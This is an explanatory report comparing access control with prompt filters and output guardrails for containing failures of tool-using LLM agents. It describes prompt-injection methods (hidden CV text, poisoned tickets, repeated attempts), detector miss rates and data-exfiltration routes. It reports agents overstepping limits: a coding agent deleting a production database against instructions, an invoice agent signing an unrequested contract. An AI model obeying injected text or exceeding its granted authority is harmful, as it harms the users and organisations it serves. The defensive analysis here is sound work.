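# Access control versus prompt filters and output guardrails for LLM agents: which contains failures better

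## What prompt filters, output guardrails and access controls do in an agent

A large language model (LLM) on its own produces text. An LLM agent is a program in which such a model works towards a goal by calling software tools, for example to search a database, send an email or pay a bill, and using the results to choose its next step. A tool call is a request to run a tool with particular values. Developers have built such tools quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

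Organisations restrain agents in two broad ways. Prompt filters and output guardrails check the text that goes into and comes out of an agent. Access control sets rules, enforced outside the model, on what each identity may read or do. The two approaches act at different points in an agent's work, and much of the argument about which contains failures better depends on where those points are.

### One refund request, from message to reply

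A shop might have a support agent that can read tickets, look up customer accounts and issue refunds. A customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund.

The message first goes through a prompt filter, a classifier or second model that screens text before the agent acts on it. OpenAI's developer guide, *Guardrails and human review*, includes an example for a customer-support agent, in which a second model reads the incoming message and stops the run if the customer wants help with maths homework. If a filter misses a hostile message, the agent handles it as if there were no filter. A false alarm denies an honest customer a refund, which is one form of over-blocking. When attacks are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber genuine ones. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that if 1% of cases are attacks, only 22.7% of the alarms from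 the best locally run judge model would be genuine.

What a filter catches also depends on how it is set up. By default, OpenAI's input check runs alongside the model to save time, so the agent may already have run tools when the check trips, as OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns. In a separate OpenAI guardrails library, a check that fails to execute is treated as having found nothing, unless the developer switches on a strict mode. The input check in the developer guide also covers only the user's opening message to the first agent in a chain, so it doesn't cover the text of an old ticket that the shop's agent opens later. Developers can run filters more often, and NVIDIA's *LangChain Integration* describes checks that run before and after every call to the model.

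Next the model reads the shop's instructions, the customer's message and the ticket history together. This makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct when the attacker addresses the agent, and indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads while working, such as a ticket that somebody else wrote. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traced this weakness to how the models work. They predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, with no inherent separation between data and instructions. SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, can be properly fixed because a database can keep commands and data apart. He doubts that prompt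 injection will ever have such a fix, and prefers to call an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to use it for them, such as a support agent that refunds a stranger.

Tool exposure is the developer's choice of which tools to offer the model, and it limits which calls the model can request. If the agent has no refund tool, no wording in a ticket can make it call one. If the developer offers a tool that is too broad, such as one that runs any database query, the later checks have to block every harmful query.

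Suppose the model now proposes a tool call to refund £40 for an order to the original card. Before an ordinary program dispatches the call, there can be per-call authorisation, a check on whether the rules permit this call with these values. The policy engine, a program outside the model that makes this decision from written rules, might confirm that the order belongs to the customer who opened the ticket, that the refund does not exceed the price paid and that the money goes back to the card that was charged. *ToolFence* (2026), which proposes a system of this kind, points out that a content filter or a check on the tool's name may accept a call to the right tool after an attacker has changed the recipient or the amount. Per-call authorisation still depends on how well the rules are written, since a missing rule can let a bad refund through and an overly strict one can block a good refund.

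A developer can also require a person's approval at this point. In OpenAI's guide, the run pauses before the agent cancels an order and resumes from the same state once someone has approved or rejected the call. The toolkit's tool guardrails also have uneven coverage. They inspect calls to tools that developers define as functions, before and after each call runs, but OpenAI notes that they do not cover its built-in shell tool, which runs commands on a computer.

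To reach the refund system, the dispatching program presents a credential, such as a key or token. The agent identity is the account or credential under which an agent's requests reach other systems. The refund system then establishes who is calling (authentication) and determines whether that caller may take this particular action (authorisation). Surapani and colleagues keep the two apart because each maps to a different failure. When authentication fails, an impostor gets in, perhaps with a stolen key. When authorisation is too loose, the genuine agent can do things that nobody meant to permit, for example because a developer lent it the key of a manager who may refund any order.

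The customer database applies its own permissions to the same identity. If those permissions cover every customer, the database allows a lookup of fifty thousand strangers just as it allows a lookup of the kettle buyer. The results go back to the model and can contain a new prompt injection, because customers wrote some of the data.

The agent drafts its reply last. An output guardrail, which may be a classifier, a model or a rule, screens that reply before release for content such as another customer's card number. If the guardrail misses the number, the customer sees it. Even if the guardrail blocks the number, the agent has already looked it up and sent the refund from the shop's account. A guardrail on the final reply also can't screen data that left by another route, such as an email the agent sent three steps earlier.

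An agent's granted authority is everything its credentials and tools let it read or do. Its needed authority is what the task requires, which for the kettle refund was one ticket, one account and one payment of £40. Least privilege is the principle that granted authority should be no larger than needed authority. Security engineers have long applied it to people and ordinary software. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that respondents to a US government inquiry on agent security widely agreed that such established principles remain relevant but need adapting. For the identity vendor Okta, in *How to implement least privilege for AI agents*, adapting them means replacing the broad, lasting access that older systems gave a role with access that covers one task and then expires.

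### Failures without an attacker

These failures can happen without an attacker. The shop's agent might misread the ticket and refund the wrong order, or refund the right one twice because the first confirmation was slow to arrive.

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, describes a real case in which a coding agent deleted a live production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. She attributes the failure to relying on the instruction as the only safeguard, which she calls "Pretty Please" enforcement: the developer writes a rule into the prompt and trusts the model to comply. This is a form of soft enforcement, her term for any check that depends on a model's judgement and is therefore probabilistic. Hard enforcement is deterministic, as when a database rejects a delete command from an account without delete permission. A prompt filter would have had little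 to detect in this case, since nobody had sent the agent anything malicious.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a harder, hypothetical case. An agent that processes invoices notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor may be on the approved list and the price under the limit, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would recognise a new commitment and ask someone, and conventional software would stop because its rules did not cover the case. The agent, however, may infer that renewal serves the task. Text filters would find nothing hostile, and an access rule that checks only payee and amount would allow the payment.

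### How often, and how much

This debate mixes the question of how often a failure occurs with the question of how much the organisation loses when it does. David C separates the two when he writes that the best hope against prompt injection is to reduce its likelihood or its impact.

Invented figures for the shop show why the difference matters. Suppose ten manipulations a year would succeed without a filter, and a good filter cuts them to one. If the agent can refund £50,000 to any card, that one could cost the shop £50,000, whereas all ten would cost at most £400 if each refund were capped at £40. But if there are thousands of attempts at £40 each, the shop still loses a great deal unless it also limits the total. Surapani and colleagues count such cumulative limits among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation.

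Filters and permissions can both affect how often failures happen and how large they are. A policy engine that rejects a bad refund prevents a failure, and an output guardrail that masks one of two leaked card numbers makes a failure smaller. Size still needs its own measure, and OpenAI offers three terms for discussing it. An agent's reachable surface is the data, systems, actions and destinations available to it. Its effective blast radius is the harm still possible once controls are in force. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential thing it can finish before an independent decision intervenes. An agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies shows how these can differ. Requiring approval before it sends anything limits the sending, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and may still disclose them through another permitted path.

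### Who argues for what

The case for access control often starts with timing. WorkOS's *Guardrails AI for AI agent security* (2025) reviews Guardrails AI, an open-source framework for validating model outputs, and observes that the framework assumes an agent that is already authorised and running. NHIMG, a group that publishes and sells training on "non-human identities" such as service accounts and agents, drew on that article to argue that guardrails operate "after access has already been granted", so they can reduce exposure but cannot prevent overbroad delegation. Elsewhere NHIMG notes that an agent told not to reveal sensitive data may still be able to retrieve it. PlainID, an authorisation vendor, makes the stronger claim that if access exists, the agent will eventually use it. All three have an interest in the argument. WorkOS sells login and user-management software, and its article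 closes with a note that it advocates its own product.

The claim about timing needs qualifying, because the shop's prompt filter acts before any tool call if the agent waits for it, and a tool guardrail acts before the refund. Credentials are granted earlier, but a policy engine that checks each refund also works after that grant. The important difference is which protections remain when a check misses something. WorkOS's article is also mostly about who may reach the agent. Verifying the identities of the customer and the agent does not limit what the agent can do with the manager's key it holds. The argument that narrow permissions cap the loss is stronger, but it depends on authorisation and on somebody having made those permissions narrow.

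That argument has support from outside the identity industry. David C advises designers to rely more on deterministic safeguards that constrain what a system does than on keeping malicious content away from the model. He also cites a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The shop's agent, while reading the kettle buyer's ticket, could then do only what the kettle buyer could do.

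A rival position is that identity and permissions leave out purpose. In *The role of intent in securing AI agents*, Apelblat argues that identity-based controls establish who owns an agent and what it can reach, but do not assess whether a given action should go ahead. Two agents may call the same cloud service, one to observe and the other to make changes, and end up with the same broad access. A July 2026 article in The Hacker News makes a similar argument and includes a rule that would suit the shop: a support agent may read ticket history but may not export customer data in bulk. Apelblat runs Token Security, and the article promotes that company, so this too is a vendor's case. But the point about purpose does not depend on the product. The invoice example illustrates it, and Surapani and colleagues note that an ordinary permission to read files carries no record of the task it is meant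 to serve. The remedy is less settled. Apelblat would activate permissions when an agent's declared intent and its circumstances match parameters that people approved in advance. Something must still judge whether an action fits the declared purpose, and if another model does this, its judgement is soft in Baracaldo's sense.

Others argue against choosing one over the other. OpenAI states that "No single control layer can determine that an action is safe", and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends independent controls that each cover the failures of the others. WorkOS itself calls output validation and authentication complementary. The remaining disagreement is about priority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends preferring deterministic controls wherever a security property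 can be expressed outside the model, and using probabilistic ones to detect and reduce the remaining risk. Filters are still useful because no permission setting stops a support agent from being rude or from flattering a customer's mistaken belief, and Baracaldo accepts soft enforcement as the best available for such fuzzy rules. NHIMG allows that output filtering may be enough for a low-risk agent that only summarises, while a support agent can do real damage through its tools alone.

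### The word "guardrail"

Vendors use "guardrail" for almost any of these controls. Llama Guard, for example, is a family of small models that classify text by type of harm. *AgentTrust* (2026) objects that such a classifier is not "action-aware", because its verdict on a command that wipes a disk depends on the surrounding words and doesn't account for the deletion being irreversible. The same paper lists guardrails from Invariant Labs that match tool calls against patterns. LangChain, which makes a popular toolkit for agents, divides guardrails into deterministic and model-based ones, and Google Cloud lets customers write theirs as plain-language instructions or as code. The identity vendor Aembit counts identity and access control as the most critical layer of guardrails, and DataRobot's *How much guardrail does your AI agent need?* includes permissions and transaction limits. Under these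 last two definitions, access control is a kind of guardrail, so it makes no sense to compare the two as alternatives.

In the rest of this report, prompt filters are checks on incoming text and output guardrails are checks on outgoing text. A rule-based check on a tool call is per-call authorisation, which is part of access control, whatever its vendor calls it. A model that evaluates tool calls doesn't fit cleanly into either group, because it operates at the same point as access control but is prone to the same kinds of errors as filters, so this report refers to it separately.

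## Why limited access should limit damage, and where the argument stops

In the early 1970s, engineers developed the argument that narrow permissions limit damage. Many people had begun to share a single computer, and not all of them were allowed to see everything on it. Most of the argument applies to agents, but it assumes that a computer can tell who is behind each request, which is hard to arrange when a language model writes the requests.

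### Rules for shared computers

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for controlling access to stored data. Its opening section gives the example of an airline reservation agent who may make or cancel bookings for passengers he can name. The airline might still not let him print the full passenger list, so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. An LLM support agent that can open the account of the customer who wrote in, but cannot export every account, works under the same kind of rule.

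Limiting an agent's access applies the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder valued mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. The limit works even if nobody predicted the error, whereas a filter's designers need some idea of what an attack looks like.

A second principle, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to grant a permission, a legitimate user is refused and complains. If the administrator instead keeps a list of forbidden things and leaves one out, the system allows it, and in normal use nobody may notice. A prompt filter that looks for attacks likewise allows any it doesn't recognize, so its misses tend to go unnoticed. David C is wary of filters that block known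 bad phrases because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. The drawback of refusing by default is that every forgotten permission blocks legitimate work.

Complete mediation, a third principle, requires checking every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that this depends on a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They also distrusted systems that save time by remembering an earlier approval, since the user's authority may have changed.

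The program that does the checking must itself be trustworthy. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) had already described what that would take. It was written for a panel advising the US Air Force on how to defend shared computers against a malicious user, defined as someone with a legitimate account who tries to take over the system. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do.

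Anderson set three requirements for such a mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because otherwise an attacker can change it. It must always run, and if the system suspends it for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. He showed how a Honeywell system failed. The hardware confined each program to its own memory, but suspended this check whenever the operating system acted on a program's behalf. The operating system and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely.

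A small policy engine in front of an agent's tools can plausibly meet these requirements. A language model that judges tool calls cannot meet the third, because nobody can test it on all the text it might receive. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, observe that a probabilistic monitor might correctly deny unauthorised access 99% of the time and still let attackers through the other 1%. Passing a round of attack tests doesn't prove that a system is secure, either. Anderson's panel reported that every known team of hired attackers had succeeded, and that if one ever failed, the system's security would still be unknown.

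Even a perfect monitor only enforces the list of permissions it has, so if that list lets a support agent refund any order to any card, the monitor will allow it. The monitor also has to check actions at a point where their meaning is clear. An agent that operates a web browser may send only clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can't distinguish opening a ticket from issuing a refund. Christodorescu and colleagues consider finding the right point an open research problem.

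### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

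A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed it and the billing records were lost.

This was partly a breach of least privilege. The compiler needed to write to one file in the directory but had permission to write to all of them. With a narrower permission, the billing records would have survived. But the same trick would have worked on the statistics file, which the compiler did need to write to, and Hardy notes that any solution has to protect that file too. Narrower access would have limited the damage to one file, but it would not have removed the confusion that caused it.

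Hardy traced the confusion to the compiler having authority from both Tymshare and the customer, with no way to say which it was using for a given write. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging output. The customer could not give it a ticket for the billing file without already having one. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control, and gave the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*.

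Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call indirect prompt injection an agent version of the confused deputy problem. Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to agents. The compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging, so a programmer could attach the right ticket to each. A model that holds several tickets chooses among them based on everything it has read, including the attacker's text. Unless a program outside the model makes that choice, the agent can still use the shop's authority for a stranger's request.

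### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Databases once had a similar problem with SQL injection, where a visitor's text could run as a command. These attacks peaked around 2010, according to David C, and are now rare.

The fix was the parameterised query. The website first sends the database a command with gaps in it, such as "find the customer named ___". The database works out the command's structure before it receives the name, so whatever the visitor typed is treated as a value and can't change that structure. Because the database doesn't need to recognise an attack, the fix works equally well against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

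Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, place this in a longer series of vulnerabilities. Buffer overflows, in which an attacker's data spills into the memory that controls a program, and cross-site scripting, in which a visitor's text runs as code in other people's browsers, came from the same mixing of data and commands. Engineers contained both by separating data from commands. Prompt injection is hard to contain this way because natural language has no formal grammar like SQL's, which fixes where a command ends and a value begins. In an email, "please send the file to Anna" may be either a fact about what somebody wrote or an instruction to the agent.

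The separation would also be unwelcome in many tasks, because a model that ignored every suggestion in the material it read would be safer but much less useful. An agent learns to use a tool by reading its documentation, which is outside text meant to change what the agent does. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that is summarising a software bug report, finds that the bug depends on another bug, and sensibly reads the report on that one too.

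Narisetty and colleagues conclude that the separation must be enforced outside the model. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on that basis, though the conclusion fits what Anderson's panel wanted from a reference monitor. The comparison with SQL makes the approach look stronger than it is, because parameterised queries remove the confusion itself, whereas a policy engine leaves it in place and limits what the model can do as a result. How much that helps depends on how much authority the model still has.

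### A simple model of the loss

This illustrative model uses invented figures. Suppose one attack arrives, a filter misses it with probability *p*, and a missed attack succeeds in full. Let *L* be the loss possible with the authority the agent has been granted, and *N* the loss possible with only the authority it needs.

With a filter alone, the expected loss is *p* × *L* and the worst case is *L*. With narrow access alone, nothing stops the attack, so the expected loss and the worst case are both *N*. Narrow access therefore does better on average when *N* is less than *p* × *L*, which means that the share of the authority that the agent needs (*N*/*L*) is smaller than the share of attacks that the filter misses (*p*).

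Suppose a filter misses 5% of attacks, and an agent needs one customer record but can read 10,000. With the filter alone, the company loses nothing in 95% of attacks and all 10,000 records in the other 5%, an average of 500 records per attack. With narrow access alone, it loses at most one record per attack. The filter would have to miss no more than one attack in 10,000 to do as well on average.

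Another agent must be able to pay any supplier $50,000 and is allowed to pay $60,000. With the filter alone, the expected loss is $3,000. Restricting the agent to the access it needs, without a filter, still leaves $50,000 exposed. The filter is far better on average, although its worst case is $10,000 higher.

An attacker may try more than once. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* gets past the filter is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.05, this is about 0.64 after 20 attempts and 0.99 after 100. The table assumes the loss can happen only once, either because the limit covers the whole series of attempts or because somebody stops the agent after the first success.

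| Attempts | Expected records lost, filter alone | Records lost, narrow access alone | Expected payment loss, filter alone | Payment loss, narrow access alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1 | $3,000 | $50,000 |
| 20 | about 6,400 | 1 | about $38,500 | $50,000 |
| 100 | about 9,900 | 1 | about $59,600 | $50,000 |

Narrow access limits damage to the records better from the start, and its advantage grows with more attempts. For the payments, the filter still does better after 20 attempts, but narrow access does better after 100. The ranking changes at the 35th attempt, when the chance that the filter has missed at least once passes five-sixths.

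Repeated attempts clearly weaken a probabilistic defence, but the formula can exaggerate how fast because real attempts are not independent. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures that Anthropic published for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, from tests where attackers planted instructions in coding tasks and adapted them to the model. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Independent attempts at 4.7% would have given about 38% after ten and over 99% after a hundred. Some test cases were probably much harder than others, so repeated attempts on them kept failing. These figures measure a model's own resistance, not a filter's miss rate, but if the payment filter followed the same curve, its expected loss after a hundred attempts would be about $37,800 and it would keep its lead.

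How many attempts an attacker gets also depends on the defender. David C advises logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack and the early failures can reveal them. A company that responds after the third failure can stop the attacker before the 35th attempt.

The assumption that the loss happens only once matters just as much. If the $50,000 limit applies to each payment and nothing limits the total, 20 attacks cost $1 million with narrow access alone. With the filter alone, they cost $60,000 on average, because about one gets through. The ranking therefore stays the same as for a single attack, however often the attacker tries. In the records case, narrow access still loses less without the assumption. Even if each of 100 attacks hits a different task and exposes a different customer, narrow access alone loses 100 records, compared with almost 10,000 for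 the filter alone.

Within the model, using both controls always beats using one, and reduces the expected loss from a single attack to a twentieth of a record in one case and $2,500 in the other. The comparison is therefore most useful for deciding which control to add first. In the payments case, adding a filter when access is already narrow saves an average of $47,500 per attack, while narrowing access when a filter is already in place saves $500. The model leaves out how much legitimate work each control blocks, which could change the order again.

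Estimating *L* from an agent's own permissions can give too low a figure. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, points to agents that can't open sensitive data themselves but can approve another party's access to it. Agents can also influence one another, for example when one writes to a file that another reads, so permissions that look harmless separately can be dangerous together. He proposes counting the actions of every agent that a given agent can significantly influence. This estimate is deliberately cautious, because a possible path of influence may not be usable. The paper illustrates the method with an example but doesn't test it on real deployments.

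### Harm within the authority a task needs

Narrow access does not reduce the loss *N*, which was most of the total in the payments case. The problem predates agents: a bookkeeper with permission to pay suppliers can also pay a fraudulent one. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) observed that technical measures can stop people doing unauthorised things, but not things "that their job functions entitle them to do".

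Attacks on agents often look like ordinary work. In the paper by Siu and colleagues, one author went through all 45 attack tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two sets of tests for agents, and described a situation in which a real user might ask for each one. Changing the recipient of a regular payment could be theft, or it could follow a landlord's change of bank. Emailing someone's passport and bank details to an outsider could be part of a visa application. Only one person judged what was plausible, but the examples are hard to dismiss. Siu and colleagues use them to criticise filters, which can't tell from the text alone whether anyone authorised the request. The same criticism applies equally to a permission that checks only the type of action.

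The best reply in defence of access control is that organisations define "needed" too broadly. Over a year the payments agent may have to pay any supplier up to $50,000, but this morning it has to pay only one invoice for $1,200. If it is authorised to pay only that invoice, *N*/*L* falls to 0.02, and narrow access beats the 5% filter even against a single attack. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent posting a comment on one bug report needs only to open that report and write in the comment box.

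Limiting an agent to the permissions its task requires is difficult because nobody knows what those are until the user states the task. The user may then follow up with a different task, after the agent has read outside text. The system stays secure if it clears the agent's memory before working out new permissions, but it loses useful context. If it keeps the memory, an attacker's words may influence the new permissions.

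Some tasks also take their details from untrusted text. Narisetty and colleagues mention an agent that reads an email and adds any meeting it requests to a calendar. Mistakes with an invoice could lose more money, because the invoice contains both the amount and the account to pay. Existing systems often ask the user to approve such actions, but people who see many requests start approving them without much thought, and an attacker can try to mislead the user as well as the model.

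Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, separation of privilege, requires two separately held keys so that no single deception is enough. The payments agent could take bank details only from a supplier register that the purchasing department maintains and the agent can't edit. A forged invoice could then send money only to a real supplier. The register would not stop a real supplier from charging for goods that never arrived. Someone or something still has to judge whether the invoice is honest. A filter or second model that catches even half of such cases would stop payments that the permissions allow.

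### Text that misleads people

An agent can do harm without any tools. David C imagines a recruiter's system that scores CVs against a job description. A candidate hides a sentence in white text telling the model to approve the application, and the model gives a high score. The system has no authority to hire anyone, but the recruiter does, and acts on the score.

A poisoned document can lead an agent to write a misleading summary, or the agent's answer can pass on an instruction that the user then follows. Narisetty and colleagues class these as harms that controls on actions don't address. The problem grows as people rely on more text from agents.

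Access control still limits the loss in the recruiter's case, since the recruiter can reject the candidate at interview and can't, for example, change salaries. But the possible loss depends on how much authority the person reading the agent's output has. A finance director who acts on a false summary can lose more than any agent the firm would allow to make payments.

Restricting what the agent reads is a more direct remedy. An agent that answers staff questions from approved manuals is harder to poison than one that searches the open web. This follows the Biba integrity model, an older rule that Narisetty and colleagues apply to agents. Under that rule, the system should trust a program less once the program has read untrusted data. A company could label a summary made from such data as based on unverified sources. But a CV screener has to read CVs, and a recruiter can't tell from a label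 which score is wrong.

Output guardrails are more useful here than permissions because they examine the text. They can catch a suspicious link or an instruction to the reader, but they will struggle to catch the inflated score, since a genuine assessment could also read "strong candidate, 9 out of 10". Screening the CV for hidden text before the model reads it is more likely to catch the manipulation.

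### Data that leaves by a permitted route

An agent may need to read customer data and send email. Each permission is justified, but an agent with both can follow an attacker's instruction to email the data to a stranger. Access controls on the database and the mail system would not stop this, because the lookup and the message are each permitted.

Saltzer and Schroeder called the missing property confinement, which means letting a program use data without being able to release it. They compared it to giving income details to a tax adviser who must not pass them to a mailing-list firm. In 1975 few computers could do this, and the mechanisms were incomplete. Confinement remains a weak point for agents. Christodorescu and colleagues tabulate 11 attacks on real agent products and mark more violations of secure information flow than of least privilege.

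Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022, warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) against giving one agent all three of the following: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker needs the untrusted content to deliver an instruction, the private data to have something to steal, and the outside channel to receive it. Removing any one of the three stops the attack however the instruction is worded, even if every filter fails.

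This rule covers combinations of permissions, which ordinary least privilege misses because it reviews permissions one at a time. Following the rule can also mean giving up capabilities the agent needs. The shop's support agent needs all three because it reads customers' messages, looks up their accounts and writes back to them. The shop could restrict them together, so that while the agent handles a ticket it can read only that customer's account and reply only to the address on that account. If an instruction in the ticket then made the agent disclose account data, the data would go only to the customer it belongs to, which is a much smaller problem.

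Splitting the work between two agents can still leave the private data exposed. If one agent reads the untrusted messages and passes notes to another that has the private data and the outside channel, the notes may carry the attacker's instruction. This is the kind of influence that Parisel wants organisations to count. The notes have to be restricted too, for instance to an order number and a choice from a fixed list of requests.

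Some systems instead track where each piece of data came from and block it from flowing to the wrong place, but even these can leak indirectly. CaMeL is one such system, and Narisetty and colleagues report that its designers made it reveal information through whether an error occurred, without the protected data itself crossing the boundary.

The rule is also limited to data theft. An agent with no private data and no way to send messages can still delete a database if it reads untrusted text and has permission to delete. Checking each task separately is also not enough when an agent remembers earlier tasks. Siu and colleagues describe a legal research agent that helps a lawyer on Monday with a case involving a sealed witness's identity. On Friday, it mentions the name to a lawyer from another team who had asked an unrelated question. Neither lawyer attacked the system, and the agent was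 allowed to see the name when it first learned it.

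## Tests of prompt filters and output guardrails

The loss model above used a fixed miss rate of 5% for the filter. In tests, the rate depends heavily on what text the filter reads, how sensitive its owner makes it and whether the attacker can revise a failed attack. In one set of tests from 2026, miss rates for three detectors ranged from 1% to 97%.

### How a filter reaches a verdict

The simplest filters are rules that match known patterns, such as a phrase telling the model to ignore its instructions. They are fast and take little compute, but they miss attacks that are worded differently. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the rules of prompt-shield, an open-source filter he develops, on 8,276 attack prompts from three public collections. The rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly override the model's instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtle indirect ones.

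Many products use a small trained classifier alongside rules or in place of them. Developers train a language model much smaller than the one that runs the agent on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. The classifier then scores new text from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be an attack. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A classifier detects reworded attacks better than a rule does, as long as they resemble attacks in its training examples.

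A developer can also use a second full-sized language model as a judge to detect whether a text contains an injection. A judge needs no special training, but it is slower and more expensive. The same model can work as a sanitiser, which deletes suspicious passages and forwards the rest. A false alarm then removes only a few sentences instead of a whole document, but missed attacks still reach the agent.

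Output guardrails apply the same techniques to what the model writes. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an input classifier for prompts and an output classifier for answers. The output classifier checks an answer while the model is producing it, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through. The input classifier blocks prompts designed to get around the output classifier.

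### Where to set the threshold

A filter flags text that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from the AI search company Perplexity and two universities, measured this trade-off in *BrowseSafe++*. They built 38,675 pairs of web pages that were identical except that one page in each pair contained an injection. Most of the injections came from real websites. They trained a small classifier on some of the pairs and tested it on others at two thresholds.

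The table applies the classifier's results on Markdown pages to a hypothetical agent that reads 100,000 pages, 100 of which contain an injection. The catch rates are calculated from the researchers' published accuracy scores.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Injected pages caught | 94 | 84 |
| Injected pages missed | 6 | 16 |
| Clean pages flagged | about 7,400 | about 880 |
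| Share of alarms that are genuine | 1.3% | 8.7% |

The higher threshold lets through ten more attacks and avoids about 6,500 false alarms. The lower threshold is therefore worth using only if a missed attack does more harm than about 630 false alarms. That could be true for an agent that makes payments, but it is unlikely for one that summarises the news. Even at the higher threshold, more than nine in ten alarms are false, because clean pages outnumber injected ones by 999 to 1.

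Chen and colleagues had the same problem when they collected their data. A classifier flagged about 603,000 pages that a working browser agent had read, and pattern matching added several hundred thousand more. Three large models then voted on each page and identified only 58,036 that contained an instruction meant to redirect the agent. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those, roughly nine in ten of its flags would have been false. That share is acceptable for choosing pages to study but too high for a filter that blocks every page it flags.

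Large models used as judges also traded missed injections against false alarms, but struck different balances. On the Markdown pages, GPT-6 Astra missed about 3% of injections and flagged 15% of clean pages, while Claude Opus 5.5 missed nearly a quarter of injections and flagged under 4% of clean pages. The small classifier did better overall and cost about $0.18 per thousand pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the large models. However, it was trained on pages from the same collection, so its lead might shrink on other material.

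### When the text changes

A threshold that works on one kind of text can fail on another. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested this on the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 and a detector from Protect AI. Biswas set each threshold so that 1% of harmless standalone prompts would trigger an alarm, then applied it unchanged to other kinds of text.

The detectors missed only 1% to 14% of jailbreaks, in which users try to persuade a model to ignore its own restrictions, but 53% to 84% of direct injections. They did worst when instructions planted in a document changed the model's task without asking for anything harmful, for instance by telling it to answer in another language. They missed 69%, 69% and 97% of those instructions. Protect AI's detector also flagged 40% of ordinary documents at a threshold meant to flag 1%.

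Biswas attributed the misses to the detectors having learned to respond mainly to harmful content, whereas an injection is defined by who gives the instruction. Protect AI's detector gave a set of harmlessly worded instructions an average score of 0.52 when they stood alone and 0.07 when they were embedded in ordinary documents, although only the embedded instructions are indirect injections.

The paper's title refers to the scores of the missed attacks, which averaged below 0.01, as if the text were almost certainly safe. The scores are this low partly because Biswas had to set the thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028 to keep false alarms at 1%, so any missed attack necessarily had a low score. The scores of the attacks the detectors caught are more worrying. The larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 78% of the harmful instructions planted in documents, but its average score for those it caught was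 only about 0.09. With a threshold of 0.5, it would have missed at least four in five of them.

Calibration error, a common measure of such scores, would not have revealed the problem. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the texts it scores at 10% are attacks. On the harmful instructions, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had a calibration error of only 0.06. But 60 of the 838 documents in that test were attacks, so a detector that scored every document zero would have had an error of about 0.07 while catching nothing. The rarer attacks are, the lower that detector's error, so a buyer should ask for the error on attacks alone, which was 0.91 for Prompt Guard 2.

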